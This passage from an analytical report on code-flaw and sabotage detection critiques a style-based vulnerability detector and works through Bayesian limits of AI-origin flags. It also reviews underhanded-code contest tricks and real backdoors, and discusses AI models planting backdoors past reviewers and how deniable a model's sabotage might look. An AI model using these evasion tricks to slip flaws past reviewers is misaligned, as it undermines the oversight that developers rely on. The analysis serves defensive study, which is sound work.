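| DiverseVul | 6% | 31.2 | 31.8 | 10.9 |

The paper gives VulStyle's F1 on VulDeePecker as 97.76, but that figure is the model's precision. The paper's counts of right and wrong answers give an F1 of 93.6, which reduces VulStyle's lead over the next model from several points to 0.2. On Devign, VulStyle's F1 of 62 is much less impressive than it looks, because flagging everything as vulnerable would have scored slightly higher. The model still has some value there, since it was right 65% of the time, while giving the same answer every time would have been right at most 54% of the time.

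On DiverseVul, VulStyle flagged 3,651 functions, but only 868 of them were labeled vulnerable, so about three in four flags were false positives. It also missed 55% of the vulnerable functions. UniXcoder, a general-purpose code model without the style features, did slightly better.

There is also reason for caution about the model's best score, which was on BigVul. The paper reports that the BigVul test had 33,050 functions, exactly as many as the DiverseVul test, although BigVul is about a third smaller overall. This may only be a reporting error.

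### How much the style features add

To find out what each input contributes, Biringa and colleagues trained versions of the model without some of the inputs. They give detailed results for BigVul only:

| Inputs | F1 on BigVul |
|---|---|
| Program text | 47.1 |
| Text and tree nodes | 58.6 |
| Text and style features | 61.0 |
| All three | 95.1 |

Style features add 14 points when the model otherwise has only the text, but 36.5 points when it also has the tree nodes. Such a large jump is surprising because style features and tree nodes overlap so much. In the table, the full model beats the best partial version by 34 points, which also doesn't match the 4 to 18% given in the paper's own summary.

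The text-only version is also a weak baseline. CodeBERT, which also works without tree nodes or style features, scored 83.8 on the same test. VulStyle beat CodeBERT by 11 points on BigVul, 5 on Devign, about 3 on REVEAL and DiverseVul, and 0.4 on VulDeePecker. These smaller gains can't be credited entirely to style, because the two models also differ in their training data and use of syntax trees. Biringa and colleagues call style "a complementary signal rather than a dominant predictor".

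### Wrong labels and copied code

Checking hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would take far too long, so the creators of most vulnerability datasets collect commits that fixed a vulnerability and label every function those commits changed as vulnerable. This can mislabel functions that had no flaw. For example, a fix might require one function to take the size of a buffer as an extra input. The commit must then also change every function that calls it to supply the size, so all of them are labeled vulnerable even though only the first was at fault.

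In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) measured how much labelling errors matter. They examined 70 functions labelled vulnerable in each dataset and judged 80% of the labels correct in Devign and 54% in BigVul. When they scored LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT, against the corrected labels, its precision fell by 29% on Devign and 50% on BigVul.

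Stricter reviewers found even more errors. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, did not count a function as vulnerable just because it calls a vulnerable one. They judged 47% of the labels correct in Devign, 39% in BigVul and 65% in DiverseVul. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, judged only 24% of Devign's labels correct. *DiverseVul* (2023) reports that 4% of its labels were wrong because a commit had merely changed the spacing in a function. Such errors are especially troublesome for a style-based detector because they could teach it that untidy code is vulnerable.

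Copied code is a separate problem, because a classifier can recognise a test function that was in its training data. Croft and colleagues found that 17% of the functions in BigVul, 10% in Devign and 84% in Juliet, a collection of artificial examples, were near-copies of others. When they removed copies shared between the training and test data, LineVul's overall score fell by 14% on Devign and 10% on Juliet but did not change on BigVul. Copies therefore probably don't explain VulStyle's high score on BigVul, but they might help explain its high score on VulDeePecker, which also contains artificial examples.

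BigVul seems to have other accidental clues. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the number of times each word appears in a function. Word counts can't show whether a program checks a buffer's size before writing to it, but the classifier had an F1 of 86 on BigVul, 62 on Devign and 11 on DiverseVul. VulStyle's scores fall in the same order, as one would expect if it relies partly on the same clues.

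Even with perfect labels, VulStyle would have a deeper problem because, like most detectors of its kind, it analyzes each function in isolation. Risse and colleagues studied 151 functions that really were vulnerable, and in every case they needed information from outside the function to tell that it was. For example, a function that divides by one of its inputs is safe if its callers never pass it a zero.

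High scores on BigVul have also been a poor guide to performance on whole projects. In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024), LineVul's F1 fell from 90 on BigVul to 2 on whole projects. It still caught 90% of the vulnerable code, but about 99% of its alarms were false. VulStyle scored only four points higher than LineVul on BigVul, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better on whole projects.

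Biringa and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels can inflate scores, but argue that comparisons between models remain fair because all of them were given the same tests. The comparisons are fair only if the label errors help every model equally, and a model with more inputs may be better at picking up accidental clues.

Without using these labels, Improta and colleagues compared measures of code structure, such as nesting, branching and predictability, with the number of security findings from a scanner. They did this separately for human programmers and each model. After they allowed for the length of the code, no measure had a correlation with security findings stronger than 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their measures are cruder than VulStyle's inputs, but a strong general link between the structure of code and its security should have been at least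 partly visible in nearly 800,000 functions.

### Flaws of meaning and uniform code

Biringa and colleagues expect their method to work best on careless memory handling and unchecked results. They say it struggles with semantic flaws, such as misused cryptography, numbers too large for the space reserved for them, and race conditions. It sometimes marked large cryptographic modules with logic errors as safe because they were written in a standard style. The missing check in the message board is a flaw of this kind, since the code around it can be tidy.

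A fix often changes so little code that the flawed and corrected versions have almost the same style. Ding and colleagues tested detectors on pairs of flawed and corrected code that shared at least 80% of their text. Even after training on their cleaned data, StarCoder2 labelled both versions correctly in only 2.3% of pairs and labelled both safe in 88%. Biringa and colleagues report no such test of VulStyle, but a list of statement and declaration types seems unlikely to help much when it is nearly identical for both versions.

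The other limitation they report matters more for AI-written code. They say style stops being a useful signal on templated or machine-generated code, because the style of such code is uniform. If a model writes flawed and sound functions in the same style, a detector can't use style to tell them apart.

Some AI models write more uniform code than others. When Improta and colleagues replaced all names with placeholders, code from every model they compared was more predictable than human code in Python, Java and C. Claude Opus 4.8, which they tested separately, wrote functions closer in size to those of human programmers, so newer models may be less uniform. No one has tested whether that would make style useful for finding flaws in their code.

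Models seem to have risky habits, but these may depend more on the task than on the model. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared three models given identical requests for small automation tools and found that they mostly made the same mistakes in the same kinds of program. For example, all the scripts that watched a folder for changes had a flaw that could expose files elsewhere on the computer. A reviewer might therefore learn more from what a program does than from how it is written.

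Biringa and colleagues also consider attackers who slip vulnerable functions into a project through a pull request or an update. They argue that VulStyle would be harder to fool than a detector that uses only the text, because attackers would have to change the text, structure and style together. They left testing this to future work, and Help Net Security lists it as an open question. The researchers also concede that VulStyle may miss a flaw if the style around it is normal. This is a serious gap for detecting sabotage, because a saboteur may be a careful programmer with none of the habits that VulStyle is meant to detect.

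## How much a warning about origin tells a reviewer: a worked calculation

If a team first reads the changes flagged as model-written, the number of extra flaws it would catch depends partly on its origin detector. The flaw rates of models and people matter at least as much, and so does the share of the code that models write. Nobody has measured all of these numbers for a single team, so the calculations here combine a few measured rates with assumed ones.

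### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of something after new evidence arrives. In words, the chance that a flagged change is flawed equals the share of all changes that are both flagged and flawed, divided by the share that are flagged. In symbols, with $F$ for a flaw and $A$ for an alarm:

$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A \mid F)\,P(F) + P(A \mid \text{no } F)\,P(\text{no } F)}$$

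$P(F)$ is the base rate, $P(A \mid F)$ is the true positive rate and $P(A \mid \text{no } F)$ is the false positive rate. The denominator is the total probability of an alarm, true or false. When flaws are rare, $P(\text{no } F)$ is close to 1, so even a small false positive rate can produce most of the alarms.

### Accidental flaws

Suppose that a team receives 1,000 changes, half written by models and half by people, and that 25% of the models' changes and 20% of the people's contain an accidental flaw.

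The detector's error rates are ModernBERT's measured ones from the four-way AICD Bench task by Orel and colleagues. If any label other than "human" counts as a flag, it flagged 97.2% of the machine code and 23.3% of the human code. Those rates give these results:

| Author | Changes (assumed) | Flaw rate (assumed) | Flagged | Flagged and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 500 | 25% | 486 | 121.5 |
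| People | 500 | 20% | 116.5 | 23.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 22.5% | 602.5 | 144.8 |

The detector flags about 602 changes, and 24.0% of them are flawed, compared with 22.5% of all changes and 20.2% of the unflagged ones. A reviewer who read only the flagged changes and caught every flaw in them would find about 145 flaws. Reading the same number of changes at random would turn up about 136, so the detector helps the reviewer find about nine more. The reviewer would still miss about 80 flaws in the unflagged changes.

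A better detector would barely improve on this. If the detector's mistakes have nothing to do with whether a change is flawed, the flaw rate among flagged changes is

$$P(F \mid A) = h + (m - h)\,k$$

where $h$ is the human flaw rate, $m$ is the models' flaw rate and $k$ is the share of flagged changes that models wrote. Here $k$ is already 81%. A perfect detector would raise it to 100%, and the flaw rate among flagged changes would then be 25%, the same as for model-written code in general.

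A wider gap between $h$ and $m$ would matter much more. When Improta and colleagues scanned Java functions, 19.6% of DeepSeek's had a security finding, compared with 3.0% of the human ones. If those rates replaced the assumed ones, 16.4% of flagged changes would be flawed, compared with 3.6% of unflagged ones. But Qwen's C functions had fewer findings than the human ones (6.7% against 8.9%), and at those rates flagged changes would be less likely to be flawed than unflagged ones. A team therefore has to know how the flaw rates of its own models and programmers compare before it can use a flag.

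### Sabotage by models alone

An origin detector should be most useful against sabotage if only models commit it. Assume that this is so, and that the detector is perfect. Every sabotaged change is then among the flagged ones. With $S$ for sabotage and $M$ for a model-written change, $P(M \mid S)$ is 1, and Bayes' rule becomes

$$P(S \mid M) = \frac{P(S)}{P(M)}$$

A perfect detector's flag multiplies the chance of sabotage by one over the share of changes that models write. The chance doubles if models write half of the changes and rises by a factor of 1.11 if they write 90%. The detector's only benefit here is that reviewers can skip the human changes, which saves half the reading in the first case and a tenth in the second.

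The actual share of code written by AI varies widely. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives three figures for Google over about eighteen months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers code merged at Anthropic in May 2026. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counted pull requests naming an agent as co-author across about a million critical open-source repositories.

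| Code | Share by models | Most a flag could multiply the chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | 25% | 4 |
| Google, autumn 2025 | 50% | 2 |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | 1.33 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% | under 1.25 |
| GitHub pull requests, September 2026 | over 40% | under 2.5 |
| Critical open-source projects, May 2026 | 10% | 10 |

The same perfect detector would have lost two-thirds of its value at Google in a year and a half, just because models were writing more of the code. The table mixes company figures for code with counts of pull requests, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The last two rows also probably overstate how much a flag is worth, because they are likely to undercount the models' work. GitHub treats its figure as a minimum because it includes only agents it can detect, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents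 opened 110 million pull requests*, and a count of named co-authors misses agents that leave no name.

A flag also multiplies a very small chance of sabotage. If we assume that one change in 10,000 is sabotaged, doubling the chance makes it two in 10,000. If people plant flaws too, the multiplier shrinks to the models' share of the sabotage divided by their share of the code. Where models write half the code and commit half the sabotage, the multiplier is 1, so the flag leaves the chance of sabotage at one in 10,000.

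### A detector for sabotage itself

Suppose instead that a detector looks for sabotage directly, catching 90% of sabotaged changes and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that it runs on a million changes, of which one in 10,000 is sabotaged. No published detector has shown such rates on real sabotage, and the base rate is a guess.

There are then 100 sabotaged changes, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless changes, which is 9,999. Of the 10,089 alarms, about one in 112 is real.

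People tend to expect a much higher figure from a detector this accurate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins. In its example, a small office produces a million log records a day, and intruders cause about 20 of them. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records.

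The false positive rate dominates in the code example too. Catching every sabotaged change instead of 90% would only raise the share of real alarms from 0.9% to 1.0%. This table keeps the true positive rate at 90% and varies the other two assumptions:

| Changes that are sabotaged (assumed) | 1% false positives | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
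| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a figure of 12 network alerts per analyst per hour. At that pace, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to investigate all 10,089 alarms. Each alarm would get five minutes, which is not long to decide whether a code change hides something. A 1% false positive rate across the 110 million pull requests that agents drafted on GitHub in September 2026 would mean about 1.1 million false alarms in one month.

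### Ranking instead of deciding

Given these numbers, reviewers can't treat a flag as a verdict. A team short of review time might still use flags to decide what to read first. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of this shortage in data from 718 firms, where reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after the firms adopted AI agents.

This reply holds for the hypothetical sabotage detector. Its 10,089 alarms include 90 of the 100 sabotaged changes, while the same number of changes picked at random would include about one. An alarm multiplies the odds of sabotage by 90 (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), so it is strong evidence even though most alarms are false.

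However, people might not keep reading. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm, even when there were few enough to check. Some researchers reply that an analyst can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but Erbacher points out that they never tested this. Their claim seems especially doubtful for underhanded code, which is designed to look fine at a glance.

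Ranking code by origin is much less useful. When only models sabotage code, it helps as long as people still write a large part of the code. For accidental flaws, the gain was nine in about 136, and a ranking that concentrates model-written code very well would not necessarily do better.

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) show this with real commits in *Agent or Human?*. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories, removed the signatures that AI agents leave, and trained detectors to recognise agent-written commits without them. Agents had written 5.9% of the commits in the main test. Among the 1% that one detector rated most likely to be agent-written, agents had written 31.6%, more than five times the overall share. But with the assumed flaw rates of 25% for agent commits and 20% for human ones, 21.6% of those top commits would be flawed, compared with 20.3% of all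 commits.

Reviewers may not need a detector for such a ranking. The agents' commits stood out mainly for their long messages and large changes. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. A baseline that used only three counts (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) had an AUC of 0.789, almost as high as the 0.792 of a classifier with 32 features. Large changes may deserve a closer look whoever wrote them.

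### Projects with little AI code

A flag that a model wrote a change should be more informative where models write little of the code or a project forbids them. This is true of a perfect detector if we consider only sabotage by models. If models write 1% of the changes, a flag from that detector multiplies the chance that a change contains such sabotage by 100.

An imperfect detector can't get near that. If it flags a share $t$ of model-written changes and $f$ of human ones, and models write a share $s$, the multiplier is

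$$\frac{t}{ts + f(1-s)}$$

As $s$ gets smaller, this approaches $t/f$, which is 97.2 divided by 23.3, or about 4.2, with the AICD Bench rates. The limit now comes from the false positive rate instead of the share of AI code.

A project that bans AI code might care about a flag even when the code is sound, because the flag suggests that somebody broke the rule. But if models wrote 10 of 1,000 changes, the same detector would flag all or nearly all of those 10 and about 231 human ones. Horikawa and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Their detector ranked commits by the agent Devin well above human ones. But Devin's commits were so rare that, in a test comparing only Devin with people, they made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the commits it flagged. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that projects require contributors to disclose agent use, with an automatic check for the disclosure.

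The rarity of AI-written changes matters little for accidental flaws. At the assumed rates, a warning from even a perfect detector of AI authorship would raise the estimated chance of a flaw only from about 20% to 25%. Rarity makes no difference to the sabotage detector, which doesn't depend on who wrote the change.

### Adding what the file does

A reviewer also knows which file a change affects, and a flaw in the login code can do more harm than one in a help page. This is the strongest of the three replies, though mostly because of what the reviewer knows about the file.

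If an accidental flaw in the login code does ten times as much harm as one in a help page, an unflagged login change has an expected harm of 20.2% × 10, or 2.0, while a flagged help page change has an expected harm of 24.0% × 1, or 0.24. The team should therefore read every login change before any help page change, and use the flag only to order the changes within each group.

When the only concern is sabotage by models, the flag's value depends on who writes the sensitive files. Suppose that models write 90% of a project but only 10% of its login code. A perfect flag on a login change would multiply a reviewer's estimate of the chance of sabotage by 10, compared with 1.11 across the whole project. With the AICD Bench error rates, the multiplier for login code would be about 3.2.

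The sabotage detector benefits most. If 1% of the million changes affect login and permission code, and half of the 100 sabotaged changes are among them, that group contains 50 sabotaged changes in 10,000, a base rate 50 times as high as before. The detector would flag 45 of the sabotaged changes and about 100 harmless ones, so 31% of its alarms would be real, and a small team could check all 145. This assumes that the detector makes no more mistakes on login code than elsewhere. The other 50 sabotaged changes would be in files where the team has decided not to follow up alarms.

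## Programs written to hide a flaw: the Obfuscated V and Underhanded C contests

Saboteurs rarely admit to planting flaws, so contests are a useful source of programs known to contain deliberate ones. Since 2004, programmers have competed to write code that looks correct but secretly misbehaves, and then explained the trick. Their entries show that a serious flaw can fit into a short, readable program. Simple tools can find many of these flaws but can't show whether they were deliberate, because the best entries look like ordinary mistakes.

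### Rigged elections and lost luggage

The earliest contest Wheeler could find was the Obfuscated V Contest, which Daniel Horn started in October 2004, a few weeks before the US presidential election. In *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, Horn (2004) mentioned recent electronic voting scandals and asked for "C code that appears correct but does the wrong thing when counting votes".

Under the rules in *The Obfuscated V contest*, each program had to read a list of votes for Kerry, Bush, Nader or anyone else and print the totals. Programs in one category could favour a candidate at any time. Those in the other had to count correctly until election day and favour a candidate only then, so Horn planned to test them the day before. On election day, judges would read all the programs, choose the one in each category that looked most correct, and run it. It would win if it miscounted; otherwise,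 the judges would move on to the next most convincing program.

Horn's contest inspired the Underhanded C Contest, which ran eight times between 2005 and 2015. Scott Craver of Binghamton University, who had entered Horn's contest, organised it. The hidden misbehaviour changed from year to year, and included skimming money from financial transactions and leaking information to an eavesdropper.

Craver's rules gave extra points for plausible deniability, meaning the flaw could pass for an honest mistake even after someone found it. In one Underhanded C Contest round, about misrouting luggage, a flaw was worth more if it could pass for a "newbie coding mistake". The trick didn't have to be technically advanced. The judges praised one runner-up, a very readable 71-line program, for fooling the eye instead of exploiting a technicality.

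### Faking a nuclear warhead

The 2015 round used a real problem in arms control. Two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and each wants proof that the other is not destroying fakes. An inspector could scan each warhead for the radiation pattern of plutonium, but the scan would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The countries therefore agree on a program that compares the scan with a reference pattern and outputs only "yes" or "no".

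Entrants had to write the comparison so that it reliably rejected fakes in general but accepted one under special conditions that the inspected country could arrange. The Underhanded C Contest (2015) gave more points to short, readable programs, and to hidden conditions that were easy to arrange but rarely arose by accident. Entrants explained the trick in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without knowing it.

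The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons, sponsored the round. Its *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* warns that no standards exist for writing or reviewing this kind of software, and that a program like the winning one could let countries "take credit for disarmament without actually disarming".

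*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries, about a third of which used the same trick with NaN ("not a number"). NaN is the special value a computer stores when a calculation, such as zero divided by zero, has no defined answer. Any test of whether NaN is above or below another value is treated as false, so a program that rejects a warhead only if its similarity score is below a threshold will pass a warhead whose score is NaN.

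Most of these entries did not make the shortlist. Some assumed that the inspected country could tamper directly with the program's input, which the judges considered unrealistic, and some needed contrived circumstances. Others divided without first checking whether the divisor was zero, which C programmers notice at once.

The judges also distrusted code that was more complicated than its job required. They found one runner-up somewhat suspicious because it copied a plain list of numbers into an elaborate data structure when a simple loop would have done. They called another very complex and "ultimately suspicious". All these warning signs come from comparing the code with what the task needs, which a stylometric classifier doesn't do, and they don't depend on who wrote the program or on that person's usual habits.

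Some entries misbehaved only after a change to the computer itself, such as a reset clock. Inspection experts told the judges that they couldn't completely rule out such tampering, because of who would have physical custody of the machines. The judges still tended to prefer programs that someone could fool by placing an unusual object in front of the scanner, since these needed no further assumptions.

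Two parts of Linus Åkesson's winning program used different formats for the same numbers, so the comparison misread the scan and could accept a warhead with most of its nuclear material removed. The program was only about 60 lines long and used a standard method of comparison. Craver writes that a reader who missed the mismatch would find nothing else in the code even slightly suspicious.

One runner-up was even easier to excuse, because its flaw was a single missing letter. But the flaw worked only if the scan contained an extreme value that a real object was unlikely to produce. An entrant therefore needed a believable mistake that also did something useful for the attacker, when the attacker chose.

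### Checking 40 rigged vote counters

Wheeler studied the Obfuscated V entries to see whether simple countermeasures would have exposed them. Wheeler's 2010 thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, had suggested that such countermeasures would expose many programs of this kind, but Wheeler found no evidence that anyone had measured how many. Horn had published the code of all the judged entries, which made it possible to count them. Forty programs were usable, including two of Wheeler's own.

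Twenty-five of the 40 relied on one of five problems. Nine misused macros, which are abbreviations that a C compiler expands into other code. Seven confused similar characters, such as a lowercase L and the digit 1. Five read or wrote outside the memory reserved for their data. Two hid working code in what looked like a comment. The last two used a single equals sign, which sets a value, where they needed a double one, which compares two values. Many programmers have made this last mistake by accident.

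Wheeler then chose five countermeasures and worked out which entries each would catch:

| Countermeasure | Entries caught | Caught by no other countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler warnings | 15 | 7 |
| Strict limits on macros | 9 | 5 |
| A ban on names that look like digits | 8 | 6 |
| A memory checker that watches the program run | 5 | 2 |
| Coloured text and reformatted comments | 2 | 1 |
| At least one of the five | 30 | |

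The top-scoring entries in both categories were among the 15 that triggered a compiler warning pointing to the flaw. Of the ten entries that no countermeasure caught, one should have triggered a warning about misleading indentation, but the compiler apparently had a bug. Six others looked suspicious to Wheeler, for example because they used odd constructions or repeated a remarkable amount of code. The remaining three did not look suspicious to him. One of these checked for the same lowercase letter twice instead of checking for the lowercase letter and the capital.

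Wheeler judged that 15 of the 40 programs looked suspicious and 25 looked innocent. The countermeasures caught 9 of the suspicious programs and 21 of the innocent-looking ones. With so few programs, the difference could be chance, but it has a plausible explanation. An entry that imitates a common mistake looks natural to a reader, but compiler warnings are designed to catch common mistakes. A bizarre construction is easier for a person to notice, but there may be no compiler warning for it.

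However, whether code looks suspicious is partly subjective. The contest's own scores, which were based in part on how believable the code was, averaged 4.8 out of 10 both for the programs that Wheeler found suspicious and for the rest.

### When the official explanation was wrong

The contest's organisers knew that every program was supposed to be malicious, and they published a short explanation of each. Wheeler found that four of these explanations were wrong or misleading, or didn't match the published code.

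Two of the four cases are weak evidence of how hard the flaws were to find. In one, the published program had no flaw, so Wheeler left it out of the 40. In the other, the explanation was probably just badly worded. In a third case, the program was harmless, and the malicious part was in the command for compiling it, which the organisers had not documented.

In the fourth case, the organisers blamed a zero that stood in place of a letter O. The program did contain that swap, but votes went to the wrong candidates mainly because of an arithmetic error on four other lines. The organisers knew the program was malicious and could see that it miscounted, yet they still misidentified the main cause. Someone reviewing an ordinary pull request wouldn't even know that there was a flaw to find.

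Wheeler also had trouble finding some of the flaws at first, even with the explanations, but found it easier with time. This may mean that reviewers can learn to recognise underhanded code, but the order may also have helped, since the entries ran roughly from hardest to easiest. Experiments with human reviewers are a better way to test whether they can learn this.

### How far to trust the 75%

Wheeler chose the countermeasures after studying the flaws, so the figure of 30 out of 40, or 75%, is not an estimate of how many flaws the same measures would catch in new programs. Wheeler anticipates this objection and reasonably replies that the aim was only to show that a few general measures can often expose underhanded code. Applying the measures unchanged to entries from another contest would provide such an estimate. Wheeler had asked for the complete set of Underhanded C entries but had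 not received it.

Other contests suggest that tricks do repeat. Joe Walker, whom Wheeler cites, observed in 2005 that a few tricks dominated the Underhanded C Contest. He named memory errors and the single equals sign, both of which are on Wheeler's list. The trick that a third of the 2015 entrants used is not on the list, so a fixed set of checks would need regular additions. The developers of Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, made such additions after an underhanded contest in 2017, changing the language and its compiler to counter or warn about dangerous constructions.

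Of the 30 catches, the 15 in the first row are measured results. Wheeler ran the compiler on the entries and counted only warnings that led directly to the flaw. The other 15 are predictions based on judgement, because Wheeler did not run the memory checker on every program, and the tool that would ban confusing names was only an idea. One of the 40 programs did not seem to miscount votes when Wheeler tried it.

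The entrants weren't trying to get past tools, either. Under the rules, human judges would inspect the entries, and Wheeler's compiler was much newer than the ones the rules allowed. A saboteur who knows which tools a project uses has good reason to test the code against them first. Wheeler recommends keeping the details of a few countermeasures private for this reason.

Finally, every program in the analysis was malicious, so the results can't show how often false alarms occur. Many entries set off warnings about unrelated slips, such as printing a number in the wrong format, and honest programs also contain such slips. Wheeler cites a study of a well-known set of C coding rules that found an unacceptably low ratio of real faults to false alarms. Ordinary warnings are easier to resolve than a sabotage alarm, because a programmer can often just correct a line without investigating anybody.

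The countermeasures also help little when code correctly implements a flawed idea. Many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018, exploited highly technical weaknesses in cryptography. Wheeler did not study those entries in detail, but concluded that specialists have to review such code in depth. The missing check on the message board would probably get past all five countermeasures too, because no single line is faulty.

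### How two real backdoors came to light

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system for someone who knows about it. Two well-known attempts to plant one in widely used software failed, and neither discovery began with someone reading the code.

The first was in 2003, in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that the developers kept the main copy of the code in a system called BitKeeper and a second copy in CVS for people who preferred it. Every night, an automatic job compared the public CVS copy with a protected one. In early November, it found a file that did not match.

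In *BK2CVS problem* (2003), Larry McVoy, whose company ran the comparison, told the kernel's mailing list about the mismatch and called it "not a big deal". The change lacked the usual pointer to an approval record, and the file's history credited it to a trusted developer, who denied making it. When another reader asked what had changed, McVoy posted the two added lines. Within half an hour, readers had recognised a backdoor, which McVoy admitted he had missed. A single equals sign, in place of the expected double one, gave full control of the computer to any program that called a certain function in an unusual way.

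In a later message, *Re: BK2CVS problem*, McVoy said that without the comparison, the change would have gone unnoticed and someone working from the CVS copy could have passed it on in a patch. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, did not see how it could have reached an official release. Nobody has identified who made the change.

McVoy had the two lines isolated and knew they were unauthorised, but still missed what they did. Several other readers worked it out quickly. The name in the file's history was apparently false, so an investigator who trusted it would have blamed the wrong person. The reliable clue was the difference between the two copies, which the saboteur couldn't have removed by writing more convincing code.

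Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in XZ Utils in March 2024 through a much less dependable process. Freund was measuring the speed of some software and wanted the computer to be otherwise idle. In a comment in *A backdoor in xz*, Freund (2024) recalls noticing that the program that handles remote logins was using a surprising amount of processor time, even for logins that failed immediately. The time was going into a part of xz. Freund then remembered an odd warning from a memory checker a few weeks earlier, during automatic tests of a database. Freund wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

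Freund (2024) reports in the public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. One part of the backdoor was only in the files that the project released for installation, so somebody who read every line in the public repository would not have seen it. Comparing the release with the repository might have exposed that part, much as the nightly comparison did for Linux.

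According to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, the discovery came weeks before Debian and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, would have included the backdoor. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), an academic analysis of the attack, attributes the discovery to "a stroke of luck".

Both attempts are known because they failed, so they can't show how many backdoors go undetected. They do show that a team can notice malicious code without understanding it. The clues that made someone look were an unexplained difference between two copies and a half-second delay, neither of which involved coding style.

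### A full stop called sabotage

The xz case also includes the kind of deniable mistake that the contests rewarded. The day after Freund's warning, sjw (2024), in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma*, pointed out another suspicious change in the project's history, which had put a stray full stop into a test in the build instructions. The full stop made the test always fail, so the build could silently leave out a sandbox, which limits what a program can do if an attacker takes it over.

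Lasse Collin, who maintains xz, removed the full stop the same day. Collin (2024), in *CMake: Fix sabotaged Landlock sandbox check*, calls the test "sabotaged". That is easy to believe given the backdoor, but the stray full stop alone doesn't show that someone put it there on purpose. A reviewer who noticed it before the backdoor came to light would probably have fixed it as a typo. The evidence of intent came from everything else people had just learned about the project.

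Contest entrants submitted an explanation with their code, so it was clear that the flaws were intentional. Without an explanation, a planted flaw can be identical to an accidental one, as in the message board example.

A compiler warning can help a team fix a flaw whether it was planted or accidental, because the correction is the same. But if the team mistakes a planted flaw for an accident, it may keep trusting the person who planted it.

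Some of the contests' deliberate flaws left a trace that accidental ones don't, since 15 of the 40 vote counters looked odd enough to attract suspicion. But the scoring discouraged such traces, and a real saboteur has a stronger reason than a contest prize to avoid them. A detector trained on all 40 entries might mostly learn to recognise clumsy sabotage.

### Would a model's sabotage look the same?

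Humans wrote all the entries in these contests, so the results apply to language models only indirectly. The countermeasures should carry over best, because a compiler gives the same warning about a line no matter who wrote it, and the comparison that exposed the Linux backdoor didn't depend on the author either.

The 75% catch rate, however, would have to be measured again for each language. Of the 25 vote counters with one of the five common problems, 14 relied on macros or memory errors, which are found mainly in C and C++. Much AI-written code is in Python or JavaScript, where programmers have no such macros and rarely manage memory by hand. Some of the contests' tricks are therefore unavailable in those languages, and some of the countermeasures are irrelevant.

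Contest entrants and coding agents also work under different conditions. An Underhanded C entrant in 2015 had three months to design one small program from scratch, and could choose a structure in which the flaw would seem natural. A coding agent usually changes a few files in a project that other people designed. The project may offer fewer places for a natural-looking flaw, but a reviewer has to understand much more than 60 lines of code.

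*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) provides some direct evidence from models. Some models planted backdoors in short programs and others looked for them. More capable models were no better at getting a working backdoor past the reviewer.

Deniability may change most, because it depends on which mistakes people expect from an author. A missing letter or a stray full stop is believable from a tired person, but less so from a model that rarely makes typing errors. To judge whether a mistake is unusual for a model, a reviewer has to know what that model usually gets wrong, which is easier to find out than it is for a person. Horn couldn't have asked an entrant to write the same vote counter a thousand times under slightly different conditions, but a researcher can ask a model to do that and count how often the flaw appears.

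## Flaws that show only across many samples: the DeepSeek-R1 tests

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, wrote vulnerable code more often when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or the Falun Gong spiritual movement. Nobody could have found this pattern by reading one program, because the model also wrote a lot of flawed code when the prompt mentioned none of these. CrowdStrike found it by requesting the same programs many times and changing a few words about the customer. CrowdStrike's best-known figure is weak evidence on its own, but a stricter test of another Chinese model showed a similar gap.

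### Fifty tasks and 121 customers

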